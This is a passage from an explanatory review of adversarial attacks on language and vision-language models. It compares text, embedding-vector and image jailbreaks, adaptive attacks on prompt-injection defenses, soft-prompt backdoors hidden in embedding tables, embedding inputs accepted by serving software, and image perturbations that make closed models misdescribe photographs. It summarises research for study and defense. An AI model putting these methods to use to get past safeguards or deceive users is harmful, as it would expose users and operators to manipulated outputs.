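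These are worst-case results. Yu and colleagues prove theirs by constructing a transformer that encodes a logic puzzle, and a trained language model may be much easier to steer. An attacker also needs only a prompt that works, not the best one. Finding the exact worst perturbation of a ReLU network is NP-hard too, yet projected gradient descent routinely finds damaging ones. The proofs are consistent with the first premise, but the evidence for it has to come from experiments.

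There is a practical reason to expect text search to be slow. Text attacks can compute a gradient with respect to the embedding at each position, but they can't follow it. Suppose a token with embedding $e_i$ occupies some position, and $g$ is the gradient of the loss there. Replacing it with a token whose embedding is $e_j$ changes the loss by approximately

$$(e_j - e_i)\cdot g$$

The approximation is good for tiny changes, but replacing one token with another is a bigger change. A program can use the estimate to pick promising replacements, but then has to run the model on each one to see which ones help. The 2023 suffix attack takes about 256,000 model queries for one 20-token suffix, based on figures in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). The gradient may not even help much in choosing replacements. *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) compared 14 text optimizers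 under equal conditions and found that one without gradients did about as well as the standard gradient-guided one.

### Test cases with a guaranteed solution

When an attack fails, either the model is robust or the attack is weak. Carlini and colleagues faced this ambiguity in 2023 when they tested two published text optimizers on three models. The optimizers could insert 30 tokens into a conversation and had to make the model produce a given toxic phrase. The better one succeeded in up to 84% of cases on GPT-2 and 61% on LLaMA, but in at most 8% on Vicuna, which had been fine-tuned to behave well. Judged only by these results, Vicuna looked fairly robust.

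To test the optimizers, Carlini and colleagues built problems on GPT-2 that were certain to have a solution. They put many token sequences in front of a Wikipedia passage (a million random ones if there were too many to try) and recorded which token GPT-2 produced next. About one sequence in a million made GPT-2 produce an unusual token. They used that token as the target, and an optimizer passed if it found any sequence that produced it.

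Brute force solved all of these problems, because they were built from solutions it had already found. The better optimizer solved 11.1% of them and the other solved 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens to work with, they solved 30.6% and 9.5%. Since the optimizers usually missed solutions that were known to exist, the low attack success rates on Vicuna were not evidence that it was robust.

By contrast, when Carlini and colleagues ran projected gradient descent on the pixels fed to three open multimodal systems, one of them in two versions, they produced the toxic phrase every time, within 500 steps. They set no meaningful limit on how much the pixels could change, yet the changes stayed small, with an average Euclidean norm between 0.9 and 3.9. LLaVA needed about a third as much change as the next most vulnerable system, so details of how a developer connects the encoder affect the result.

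The most telling comparison is between Vicuna and MiniGPT-4, which connects an image encoder to Vicuna without changing Vicuna's weights. An image takes up 32 input positions, about as many as the 30 tokens available to the text optimizers. Both experiments drew their toxic phrases from the same collection. Text attacks on Vicuna succeeded at most 8% of the time, while image attacks on MiniGPT-4 succeeded 100% of the time. The experiments weren't exactly matched, but small differences in set-up are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

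Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text optimizer would make aligned models misbehave too. They reasoned partly that harmful strings might exist because the image attacks had found harmful embeddings. That doesn't strictly follow, because vectors that don't have to match any token can succeed where no token does. Their GPT-2 tests supported the conjecture more directly by showing that the optimizers of the time missed strings that would have worked.

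### The same 32 positions, filled with pixels or words

*Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (Qi, Henderson and colleagues, 2023) compares two attacks on MiniGPT-4, one through an image and one through 32 ordinary tokens placed where the image's soft tokens would go. Both searches minimized the same loss, which measured how unlikely the model was to write a small set of harmful sentences, and ran for the same number of steps.

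The text search took about 12 times as much computation as the image search and still ended with a worse loss. Its loss was worse even than when the image search could change each pixel value by at most 16 levels out of 255, although the text was allowed to be gibberish. The optimized text weakened the model's refusals on some kinds of request, but less than the images did.

Qi and colleagues also counted the possibilities. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has three colour values per pixel with 256 levels each, and they assumed a dictionary of 10,000 words for the text:

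$$256^{3 \times 224 \times 224} \approx 10^{362507} \qquad\text{against}\qquad (10^4)^{32} = 10^{128}$$

The enormous difference in size proves little about how hard the search is, because a search of a few thousand steps visits a negligible fraction of either set. The difficulty depends on how common successful inputs are and whether anything guides the search toward them. Without guidance, a larger set is no easier to search, and it is harder if successful inputs make up a smaller share of it.

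Much of the image count also comes from near-duplicates. Raising one pixel by one level adds an image to the count but hardly changes the 32 vectors that reach the language model. A text of about 90,600 words from the same dictionary has as many possible versions, $10^{362507}$, but an attacker who edits it still has to swap one word for another and run the model to see the effect.

The size of the space does limit how much of the output an attacker can dictate. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, tried to force a language model with 70 million parameters to continue with a random sequence of tokens, either by replacing input tokens or by changing embeddings freely. Fort had to replace about eight input tokens to dictate one output token, but could dictate about 24 output tokens by changing a single embedding. One embedding therefore gave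 about 200 times as much control as one token.

Most of that gap corresponds to the difference in how much information the attacker controls. An embedding in this model has 512 numbers of 16 bits each, or 8,192 bits, while a choice among 50,000 tokens carries fewer than 16 bits. Per bit of input, the text attack was 2.6 times as efficient as the embedding attack. Fort suggested that this is because training had prepared the model for tokens but not for arbitrary vectors, and called tokenization, in some sense, "a very powerful defense".

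Fort used gradient descent to search embeddings and a greedy search that tried every token at each position in turn for text, so the experiment can't separate the size of the space from the quality of the search. But it does suggest that size was not what limited text attacks in 2023. At eight input tokens per output token, 30 input tokens should be enough to dictate three or four output tokens. Carlini and colleagues used toxic phrases of one to three tokens, and found that a model that starts a harmful reply tends to continue it. The eight-to-one ratio comes from such a small model that it may not carry over to Vicuna, but if it roughly does, working attack strings existed and the optimizers failed to find them.

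### Text attacks caught up

Qi and colleagues wrote that no theory guarantees the advantage of images, and that better discrete optimizers might narrow the gap. Their text search used a method from 2020, so they measured the gap between that method and projected gradient descent.

Better text optimizers arrived almost at once. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), the paper behind the gibberish suffixes, noted that discrete tokens seem to make the search computationally difficult, but presented a search that worked on aligned models. By September 2023, Jain and colleagues were calling the discreteness of text "only a temporary roadblock". In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents recombined and tuned more than 30 existing text optimizers and reached a tenth of the loss that conventional tuning had achieved. The two kinds of search have also begun to overlap.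 In *Diffusion Language Models for Perplexity-Aware Black-Box Attacks* (2026), Al-Lawati, Eshra and colleagues searched a continuous space and decoded the results into text with low perplexity.

Nasr and colleagues provide the most serious objection to the idea that discreteness protects text. Using only text inputs, they attacked 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection, with methods adapted to each defense and plenty of computing power. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero.

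Every type of defense tested failed. Against two defenses that mark or repeat the trusted instructions in the prompt, a standard set of attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but the adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. On a benchmark of tool-using agents, the attack success rate against a model trained to ignore injected instructions rose from 2% to 96%. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of four separate detectors, and 71% of the time against the fourth. One defense depended on a test that the attacker wasn't supposed to know about. It failed 76% of the time against an attacker who didn't know about the test and 95% of the time against one who did.

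Nasr and colleagues call gradient-based attacks on language models "still unreliable" and generally recommend methods that work on the text directly. They used gradients against one defense, with 96% success, but a method without gradients reached 98% on it. Most of their results came instead from language models that proposed and revised prompts in response to feedback, and from a competition with more than 500 human participants. On a subset of the tasks, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants together succeeded on every task. This comparison favors the participants, since hundreds of people made many attempts each, but it is the reverse of the experience with image classifiers, where a program that needs little compute finds adversarial examples far better than any person can.

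Attackers can exploit the meaning of text without relying much on optimization. A person or a language model can invent a plausible reason for an instruction and rephrase the instruction if it fails. A pattern of pixels found by gradient descent doesn't need such a reason. Many of the text prompts that passed the detectors contained nothing obviously harmful, so the detectors could have caught them only by flagging many more harmless prompts.

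The first premise should therefore be narrower. Slow search protects text defenses against generic optimizers, which most of their creators used to test them, but not against people or language models that write attacks with the defense in mind. The protection is also weaker than that of cryptography, where an attack would take more computation than anyone has. Nasr and colleagues argue that the difficulty of an attack doesn't make a defense secure if a cluster of processors can overcome it in a day.

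### How much continuity explains

Some text defenses fail on images and sound for reasons unrelated to continuity. A filter that checks only the typed prompt would also miss an image that reached the model as discrete codes. Attacks that use typographic images or spoken commands work without gradients.

When a defense does examine the image, sound or vectors, and the attacker has the model's weights or a good copy of them, continuity explains why attacks are so reliable and take so little computation. In 2023, attacks on nearly the same language model succeeded 8% of the time through text and 100% of the time through continuous inputs. In another comparison that year, a text search used 12 times as much computation and still got a worse result. How much of the gap remains is uncertain, because neither comparison used the stronger text optimizers that came later, and Nasr and colleagues, who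 did use strong attacks, tested no images. They still judged their automated methods less reliable than projected gradient descent is on images, so continuous inputs probably keep some advantage, more in computation and reliability than in what a determined attacker can eventually achieve.

Developers can learn more from testing a defense on continuous inputs than on text. If a text defense survives an automated search, the search may have been too weak, as it was on the GPT-2 problems. On a continuous input, an attacker with gradients usually gets close to the worst case, so surviving a well-run gradient attack is better evidence that a defense works. A defense that only makes the search a little longer, like the detector in the toy case, will fail quickly. The advantage shrinks in black-box and transfer attacks, where the attacker cannot compute the target's exact gradients.

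## Attacks on embedding vectors

In an embedding attack, the attacker writes vectors directly into a model whose weights stay fixed. The attacker usually leaves the request as ordinary text, adds a few vectors after it, and adjusts them by gradient descent until the model starts the desired reply. Let $E(t_i)$ be the embeddings of request $t_i$, $v$ the added vectors, $F$ the model and $y_i$ the desired reply. The attacker then looks for

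$$\min_{v}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}\big(F([E(t_i);\,v]),\,y_i\big)$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is high when the model gives $y_i$ a low probability. With $N = 1$, the attacker fits the vectors to a single request. A universal attack uses a larger $N$, so one set of vectors has to work for many requests, and preferably for new ones too. The formula doesn't limit the size of $v$, because people don't inspect embeddings and so wouldn't notice large values.

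*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2023) described embedding attacks as a threat to models with public weights. On the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, the search took 8.8 forward and backward passes on average and always made the model begin by agreeing to the request. The text suffix attack of the same year took several orders of magnitude more computation. The optimized vectors matched no words, and they could not be reused directly on another model because each model has its own embedding space. Agreeing to the request also did not guarantee a useful answer, as some replies got stuck repeating one phrase.

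### One reply or the best of twenty

A year later, *Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024) reported a larger test on four open models of about 7 billion parameters. It used a standard set of 520 harmful requests and counted a reply as a success if it contained none of the usual refusal phrases. Replies were collected at 20 regular intervals during each search, and "cumulative success" is the share of requests for which at least one of these replies succeeded. The paper also reported success at a single step. For attacks on individual requests, this was the first step at which the model gave the desired opening, and for universal attacks it was the last step of the search.

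With 20 added vectors, the success rates in percent were:

| Model | Individual, one step | Individual, cumulative | Universal on unseen requests, last step | Universal on unseen requests, cumulative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 68.5 | 100 | 66.9 | 99.0 |
| Vicuna | 93.3 | 97.9 | 85.1 | 97.9 |
| Mistral | 98.1 | 99.4 | 97.7 | 97.7 |
| LlamaGuard | 95.8 | 100 | 98.2 | 100 |

The two measures can differ a lot. If each of $m$ replies succeeded independently with probability $p$, the cumulative rate would be $1-(1-p)^m$, so an attack that worked 20% of the time would score 98.8% over 20 replies. The real inflation is smaller because successive steps of one search produce similar replies, but Llama 2's rates with a single added vector were still 53.8% at one step and 89.4% cumulatively.

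Cumulative success is a fair measure of the danger from a malicious user who runs the model on their own hardware, since they can generate twenty replies and keep the best. It overstates the danger when the attacker gets only one reply.

For the universal columns, Schwinn and colleagues fitted the vectors to 130 requests and tested them on the other 390. The high rates suggest that the vectors weakened refusal in general rather than just encoding replies to particular requests. The results for Llama 2 and Vicuna are the most informative, because the Mistral version was a base model without safety training and LlamaGuard is a classifier, not a chat model.

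Nobody checked whether the replies were correct, but a separate classifier rated them significantly more toxic than normal replies for every model except Vicuna. The replies also had lower perplexity than normal ones, so the attack did not turn the output into gibberish, although repetitive text has low perplexity too.

### Who can supply vectors

Anyone with a model's weights can mount this attack, and models with public weights are now close to the best closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best closed models on December 3, 2026, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Epoch AI measured an average lag of four months since January on its own capabilities index.

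Someone who has the weights of such a model may still be unable to run it. 问舟 (2026) pointed out in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* that Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up about 1.4 terabytes even when compressed, too much for an ordinary home computer. Computing gradients takes still more memory, so attacking the largest open models requires a cluster of processors, while models of the size that Schwinn and colleagues tested fit on a single graphics card.

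Some services also accept vectors from their users, including vLLM, a widely used open-source model server, if the operator turns the feature on. According to vLLM's *Prompt Embedding Inputs*, a client can put embeddings at any position in any message, including the system message. NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings* describes the same feature in one of its own products as a "secure alternative" to text, because users can convert sensitive prompts into vectors before sending them. In NVIDIA's example the text prompt is an empty string, so a token-level defense in front of the server would have no tokens to check. The server may also report zero prompt tokens for the request. In Dynamo, another serving product from NVIDIA, embedding requests skip the tokenizer, and the front end checks only their encoding and size.

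vLLM mostly serves public models, so a user of a vLLM-based service could optimize vectors on a private copy of the model and then send them to the server, which runs the same weights. The user wouldn't need any gradients from the service.

The security notices about this feature deal with a different danger, harm to the server itself. NVD's *CVE-2025-62164*, a November 2025 entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, warns that malformed embeddings could corrupt the server's memory, crash it and possibly let an attacker run code. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-56340* (2026), the first fix only turned the feature off by default and left the underlying fault in place. The following month, OSV's *CVE-2026-55514* (2026) reported that a request made up only of embeddings could crash the server with some models. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2019* (2026) reports that precomputed image embeddings of the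 wrong width could also crash a multimodal server, even one whose model was never meant to accept them.

vLLM's *Security* guide now caps the memory that a client's embeddings may occupy, at 2 gigabytes by default. Twenty vectors of 4,096 numbers, enough for the attacks in the table, occupy about 160 kilobytes. The more relevant precaution is vLLM's advice to enable the feature only for trusted users. vLLM gives it because badly shaped embeddings may crash the engine, but it also keeps out strangers who want to change the model's behavior.

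An operator could go further and accept only vectors that exactly match rows of the embedding table, so that text filters could check them. That would rule out custom embeddings, which NVIDIA lists among the feature's uses. It would also expose a weakness in the privacy argument, since whoever runs the model can use the table to turn such vectors back into text.

### Soft prompts and altered embedding tables

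Developers also use the optimization behind these attacks to adapt models to ordinary tasks. They train a soft prompt, a short series of freely adjustable vectors, on many examples of a task and place it before each input, leaving the model's weights unchanged. An embedding attack differs in purpose and often fits its vectors to fewer examples. Because soft prompts are useful, operators have a reason to accept vectors as input, but a shared soft prompt is a file of numbers that no text filter can evaluate.

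Optimized vectors can also enter through the model file. Yang, Backes and colleagues (2024), in *SOS! Soft Prompt Attack Against Open-Source Large Language Models*, showed that someone who redistributes an open model can hide such a vector in its embedding table, so that ordinary text containing a certain token changes the model's behavior. This is a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a trigger switches on. The attacker runs the continuous search before the victim downloads the model, and the input at run time is a plain string. A classifier may not flag that string, and a perplexity filter is unlikely to block it if the trigger is a common word. Comparing the table with the original developer's copy would expose a single altered row, but many people download fine-tuned or compressed versions, in which many values differ even without an attack.

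Defenders can also search the embedding space. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, review BEEAR, a method for removing backdoors that relies on the observation that different triggers shift a model's internal vectors in roughly the same direction. BEEAR looks for a perturbation that brings out harmful behavior, then trains the model to respond safely even when that perturbation is present, so the defender doesn't need to know the trigger. It reduced the success of several known backdoors to nearly zero, but was much less effective against a later one designed with such defenses in mind. Li and colleagues add that it may also work less well when the attacker's goal is very different from the harms the defender included.

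### Why not fine-tune the model instead?

Embedding attacks offer a malicious user who has the weights more convenience than new capability, because that user can already fine-tune the model. Schwinn and colleagues compared fine-tuning with embedding attacks on Llama 2. Fifty steps of fine-tuning brought the success rate on unseen harmful requests to 88.8%. A universal embedding attack reached the same rate after 30 steps and 93.6% after 90, with a quarter of the memory. These are meaningful reductions, but fine-tuning already required few resources. Embedding attacks matter more on a service that accepts vectors but doesn't let its users alter the model.

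Embedding attacks are also useful for testing defenses. An embedding attacker can directly write any soft tokens that an image or a recording can produce, so a model that withstood every embedding attack of a given length would also withstand optimized pixels that fill the same positions. In 2024, Schwinn and colleagues doubted that such robustness was achievable without a considerable breakthrough, though some developers train models against embedding perturbations.

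The other reply to the objection is that an embedding attack could be a low-compute way to audit what knowledge a model still contains. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it may add the knowledge the auditor is looking for. An embedding attack leaves the weights unchanged, so whatever it extracts seems to have been there already. Such an audit would be valuable for machine unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a trained model without retraining it from scratch.

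### Looking for forgotten facts

Schwinn and colleagues tested embedding attacks on a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. On 55 questions about the books, ordinary Llama 2 answered 34.5% correctly and the unlearned version 3.6%. The best attack raised the unlearned version's score to 30.9%.

The attacked model had a hundred steps to produce the right answer and the ordinary model had one try, which makes that near-recovery less impressive. The best attack also read answers from every layer of the network, which added more guesses. With answers from the final layer only, the figure was 25.5%, lower than the 27.8% from asking the unlearned model each question 100 times with random sampling and no attack.

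Once the attack had triggered the desired opening, 9.7% of answers were right, compared with 3.6% for random sampling. In another test, vectors fitted to a quarter of the questions recovered 28.6% of the answers to the rest. Those vectors could hardly have contained the answers to the other questions, so some of the knowledge must have survived in the weights. A user who doesn't know the answer cannot pick out the right reply among a hundred wrong ones, as an auditor with an answer key can.

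Another test used TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors. A model is fine-tuned on facts about these authors and then made to unlearn some of those facts. The attacks raised the word overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones from below 0.3 to about 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, added the comparison that such an audit needs, with a model that never learned the facts. They counted the soft tokens needed to make a model produce a given answer, reasoning that successful unlearning should raise the number. On TOFU, Llama 2 needed an average of 2.95 after learning facts about invented authors, and between 3.06 and 3.40 after unlearning them by one of seven methods. The original Llama 2, which had never seen those facts, needed 3.07. None of the differences was statistically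 significant, though the counts varied so much between questions that the test could have missed a small effect. Still, an audit that can't distinguish a model that has learned the facts from one that never saw them can't establish whether unlearning worked.

Chen and colleagues then made the models produce strings of random characters, which no training set would contain. One soft token was enough to produce 150 characters, and ten were enough for more than 400. The strings must have come from the vectors, which can easily hold that much information. A string of 150 random characters contains about 980 bits, and one embedding in these models holds about 65,000. *SoK* (2025), a review of unlearning research, reports the same conclusion, that the attack is too powerful to be a reliable audit.

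The criticism doesn't apply equally to both designs. Chen and colleagues optimized their vectors toward the answer, so the vectors could encode it. Schwinn and colleagues optimized theirs toward an opening such as "Sure, the answer is", which doesn't reveal the answer. An audit of the second kind may still work, but it needs a control in which the same attack is run on a model that never learned the facts. Otherwise, some of the higher overlap on TOFU could come from replies that merely sound more like the correct ones.

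Optimized text can also supply answers to a model. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) discusses a case in which 100 tokens, optimized on fewer than ten examples, were enough for a model to reach nearly 55% accuracy on a multiple-choice biology test. The score alone doesn't show whether the text reactivated old knowledge or supplied new hints.

Fine-tuning can provide a cleaner test than the objection to it suggests. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) found that training on a few examples related to the forgotten material in one field, biology or cybersecurity, restored forgotten knowledge in the other, while training on unrelated examples restored none. Examples from one field are unlikely to contain answers from the other, so this is good evidence that the knowledge had remained in the model, and better evidence than an embedding attack without a control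 can give.

Other recent audits don't rely on embedding attacks either. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) tests unlearned models with four attacks, including an optimized token suffix and activation steering, but none that optimizes input embeddings. In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) compare a model's internal vectors before and after unlearning. They find that a simple linear readout can still recover information about the forgotten data, and that models retaining more of this information are more vulnerable to attacks that reconstruct it.

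The largest of these audits, *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026), covers 398 public models and eight unlearning methods. Most kept far more internal access to the target knowledge than a model that had never trained on it, including many that passed the standard tests of forgetting. The audit score predicted how quickly a model would recover the knowledge under further training, but not which facts would return. When the researchers trained models directly to lower the score, they succeeded, but the models recovered more of the supposedly forgotten knowledge when attacked.

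## Attacks through images

An attacker who uses an image can give the model only soft tokens that an image can produce, but needs no special access to a server. The attacker can put the image in a chat window, an email, a product listing or a web page that a software agent opens.

### Three kinds of image

Attackers use gradients to find pixel patterns called optimized perturbations. These patterns get past text defenses because they leave the typed prompt unchanged and usually contain no words to extract.

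Typographic images get past filters that ignore pictures, but a text extractor can recover the writing. Attackers can respond by making the writing hard to notice. In *Image-based Prompt Injection*, Nagaraja and Wang (2026) blended instructions into photographs so that people would overlook them. Their best configuration succeeded up to 64% of the time against GPT-4-turbo, and they needed only the model's answers. A text extractor may also miss writing hidden this way.

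A split request puts part of its meaning in the picture and the rest in the typed text, such as a photograph of an object with a typed question about buying it. A system that checks the two parts separately can approve both, even when both are in words, so it has to check them together.

Among these attacks, only optimized perturbations depend on continuous inputs. Typographic images and split requests would also work on a model that receives pictures as discrete codes, as long as the codes preserve what the pictures show.

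Any of these images can serve several goals. Of the 65 works tabulated in the survey by Jain and colleagues, 21 cover attacks meant to get past a model's safety training, 20 cover attacks meant to make its answers wrong, 14 cover attacks meant to take control of its behavior, and 11 cover attacks meant to corrupt its training, with one work counted twice. The goal matters a great deal for attacks on closed models, because an image that makes one model misdescribe a scene is much more likely to work on another model than an image that makes the first model drop its refusals.

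### One image against many requests

Qi and colleagues looked for a single image that would weaken a model's refusals in general. They collected 66 derogatory sentences about a gender, a race and humanity as a whole, and ran projected gradient descent on an image until MiniGPT-4 became more likely to write them. They then paired the image with each of 40 harmful instructions, drew ten replies to each and judged by hand whether the model had complied. The table gives the percentage of replies that complied.

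| Input added to the instruction | Identity attacks | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Harm to humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph | 26.2 | 48.9 | 50.1 | 20.0 |
| Optimized image, budget 16/255 | 61.5 | 58.9 | 80.0 | 50.0 |
| Optimized image, budget 32/255 | 70.0 | 74.4 | 87.3 | 73.3 |
| Optimized image, budget 64/255 | 77.7 | 84.4 | 81.3 | 53.3 |
| Optimized image, no limit | 78.5 | 91.1 | 84.0 | 63.3 |
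| Optimized text, 32 tokens | 58.5 | 68.9 | 24.0 | 26.7 |

The 66 sentences were insults and expressions of hostility, but surprisingly, the image also made the model more willing to explain crimes and write disinformation. Qi and colleagues compare this to training a soft prompt on a few examples of a task; here, the examples were text the model would normally avoid writing.

MiniGPT-4 was an easy target, since it complied with about half of the instructions on disinformation and violence even when the picture was an ordinary photograph. The last column is also noisy. Its percentages are consistent with a category of only three instructions, or 30 replies, in which case the drop from 73.3% to 53.3% at the larger budget would be a difference of six replies. A version of LLaVA built on the more carefully trained Llama 2 gives a cleaner comparison. On a benchmark of 1,225 text openings that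 tend to provoke toxic continuations, an optimized image raised this model's share of toxic outputs from 9.2% to 52.3%.

In all of these tests the harmful instruction was typed in plain words, so a classifier on the prompt could still have blocked it.

### Whether jailbreak images work on other models

Closed models are exposed to optimized jailbreak images only if images built on open models also work on them. Qi and colleagues tried their images on three open models, using the toxicity benchmark:

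| Image built on | Toxic outputs from MiniGPT-4 (%) | InstructBLIP (%) | LLaVA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 34.8 | 34.2 | 9.2 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 67.2 | 57.5 | 17.9 |
| InstructBLIP | 52.4 | 61.3 | 20.6 |
| LLaVA | 44.8 | 46.5 | 52.3 |

Every transfer raised toxicity, but some by much more than others. MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP share the language model Vicuna, and images built on one kept more than half of their effect on the other. Images from those two models raised LLaVA's rate by only 9 to 11 points, compared with 43 for an image built on LLaVA itself. For each pair, the table gives the strongest result from four images with different budgets, and an attacker would have to try all four on the target to know which to use.

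Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, ran a much larger test on more than 40 open models. They had another model, Claude 3 Opus, score whether each answer was both harmful and useful to someone with bad intentions, which is a stricter standard than toxicity. An image optimized on one model always jailbroke that model within 500 gradient steps, regardless of its safety training. The image had little or no effect on any other model, even one with the same encoder or language model.

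Optimizing one image against several models at once often helps an attack transfer to other models. When Schaeffer and colleagues optimized images against groups of eight models, each image jailbroke all eight in about as many steps as it took to jailbreak one, but failed on every model outside the group. They suggest that an image has so many adjustable values that the optimization can exploit each model's individual quirks without finding a weakness that other models share.

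Attacks did transfer between near copies. When models started from the same weights and differed only in some extra training data, an image built on one raised the others' scores from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the model it was built on. The effect weakened with further training. After three passes through the data instead of one, a model under attack scored about 40%, not far above its normal 30%. An image built on eight near copies of a target worked almost as well as a direct attack. But even models with identical starting weights resisted transfer if the developer had trained the projector alone before training it together with the language model.

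These findings conflict with the earlier ones less than they seem to. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that Qi and colleagues' images raised toxicity in other models, and object only that this falls short of a full jailbreak. They also say they had too little computing power to try more sophisticated attacks, and don't claim that transferable jailbreaks are impossible. Since then, *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) has reported jailbreak images that transfer.

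Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, offer an explanation that starts with two networks that compute the same function in different internal coordinates. The first turns an input $x$ into an internal vector $\phi(x)$ and outputs $w \cdot \phi(x)$. The second rotates the internal vector and adjusts its weights to compensate, so its outputs are identical. Any change to $x$ then affects both networks equally. A change $\delta$ to the internal vector does not. It shifts the first network's output by $w \cdot \delta$ and the second's by $w \cdot (Q\delta)$, where the matrix $Q$ describes the rotation. If the rotation is random and the vectors have $H$ dimensions, the strongest attack on the first network keeps on average a fraction of about

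$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

of its strength on the second, and is as likely to push in the wrong direction as in the right one. For $H = 4096$ the fraction is about 1.2%.

This is consistent with results on embedding attacks. Soft prompts that jailbroke one language model mostly had no effect on independently trained models of the same width, but they transferred among 13 fine-tuned versions of one Llama 3 model, whose internal vectors were nearly parallel.

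By this argument, a change to an image should transfer between models, because pixels are inputs. Such changes do transfer between image classifiers. Gupta and colleagues argue that vision-language models differ because the language model receives an image as, in effect, a set of vectors inserted partway through the computation, and each system's projector produces those vectors in its own coordinates. Their measurements support this. No two models represented the same pictures similarly after the projector. When they skipped the encoder and projector and optimized the vectors directly against the language model, the attack also worked on other models. They tested only systems with a separate encoder and projector, so the explanation may not cover encoder-free models such as Gemma 4 12B.

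A closed model that its developer trained independently has some protection against optimized jailbreak images, though nobody designed it as a defense and better attacks may weaken it. A secret model made by lightly fine-tuning a public one has much less protection, because attackers can download the public model, which is nearly the same.

### Making a model describe a different picture

Closed models are far more exposed to targeted misdescription, in which an attacker slightly alters one picture so that the model answers as if it had received another. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, did this with a standard method that needs no access to the target's weights. They searched for an image $x$ that solves

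$$\max_{x}\ \sum_{f \in E} \mathrm{sim}\big(f(x),\, f(x_{\text{target}})\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x - x_{\text{source}} \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Here $E$ is a set of public image encoders and $\mathrm{sim}$ measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The picture looks to people much like the source, but the encoders map it to nearly the same vector as the target. The formula does not include the model under attack.

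With a perturbation budget of 8/255, researchers altered eight photographs of well-documented historical events to move their representations toward the phrase "fake news", then asked six models whether the events were real. Claude Opus 4.6 called the events fake in 37.5% of trials, GPT-5.4 in 67.5%, Grok 4.2 in 97.5% and a Gemini 3 model in 100%. In another test, with altered photographs of ten public figures, four models failed to name the right person in 84% to 96% of cases and named the attacker's choice in 22% to 54%, so hiding an identity was much easier than substituting one. Altered images also got past moderation. Three image generators that had refused to edit a set of explicit pictures accepted at least 70% of those requests once the pictures were altered.

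Newer models are still vulnerable. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports an average success rate of 66.7% across Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and three GPT-5.6 models, compared with about 45% for the best earlier method. In *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026), one attack succeeded 69.2% of the time on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on its successor, Claude 4.7. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) describes a single perturbation that works on photographs it was not built for, so attackers may not need a new search for each picture.

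These rates depend heavily on the method and the test. In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), four older attacks scored 0% on six commercial models. The strict test required a similarity of 0.9 between the model's description and the target, but the average similarity was at most 0.06, so a looser threshold would hardly have helped. Zhang and colleagues succeeded with an old method partly because their task was easier. They chose suitable pairs of pictures by hand and often needed to change only one judgment, such as whether a photograph was real. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) cautions that such rates don't show that every other model or application is equally vulnerable.

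Image jailbreaks mostly don't transfer between models, but misdescription does, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to low-level visual representations that different models share. Gupta and colleagues' account of the projector suggests how this might work. If an altered picture of a cat produces the encoder output of a dog, each system's projector will translate that output into its own language model's representation of a dog, because it was trained to do so. Jailbreak images may mostly fail to transfer because they rely on unusual vectors that no projector has learned to translate consistently.

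Refusal training doesn't help when an altered image causes a model to misdescribe what it shows, because the model answers honestly about the wrong picture. Zhang and colleagues altered a photograph of an acne drug that causes birth defects so that it resembled a prenatal supplement, and most of the models they tested said it was safe to take during pregnancy. Text defenses don't help either, because the question and answer seem harmless without the photograph. An output classifier would need to recognize what the picture showed, and it may make the same mistake if it uses a similar encoder. Google's reverse image search made this kind of mistake when it returned results about Elon Musk for an altered photograph of Donald Trump.

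Visible text in an image offers some protection. Because models read text well, Zhang and colleagues had to quadruple the perturbation budget to 32/255 to make them misidentify medicine boxes. When they altered only the photograph in a screenshot of a news article, the attack failed on every model. Altering the whole screenshot worked, unless the user asked what the article said. Long answers also help, since a model that explains itself may name the drug it has mistaken the box for. The ability to read text also makes typographic attacks possible, but a developer can't simply train it away without losing the protection it offers.

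### Images planted by third parties

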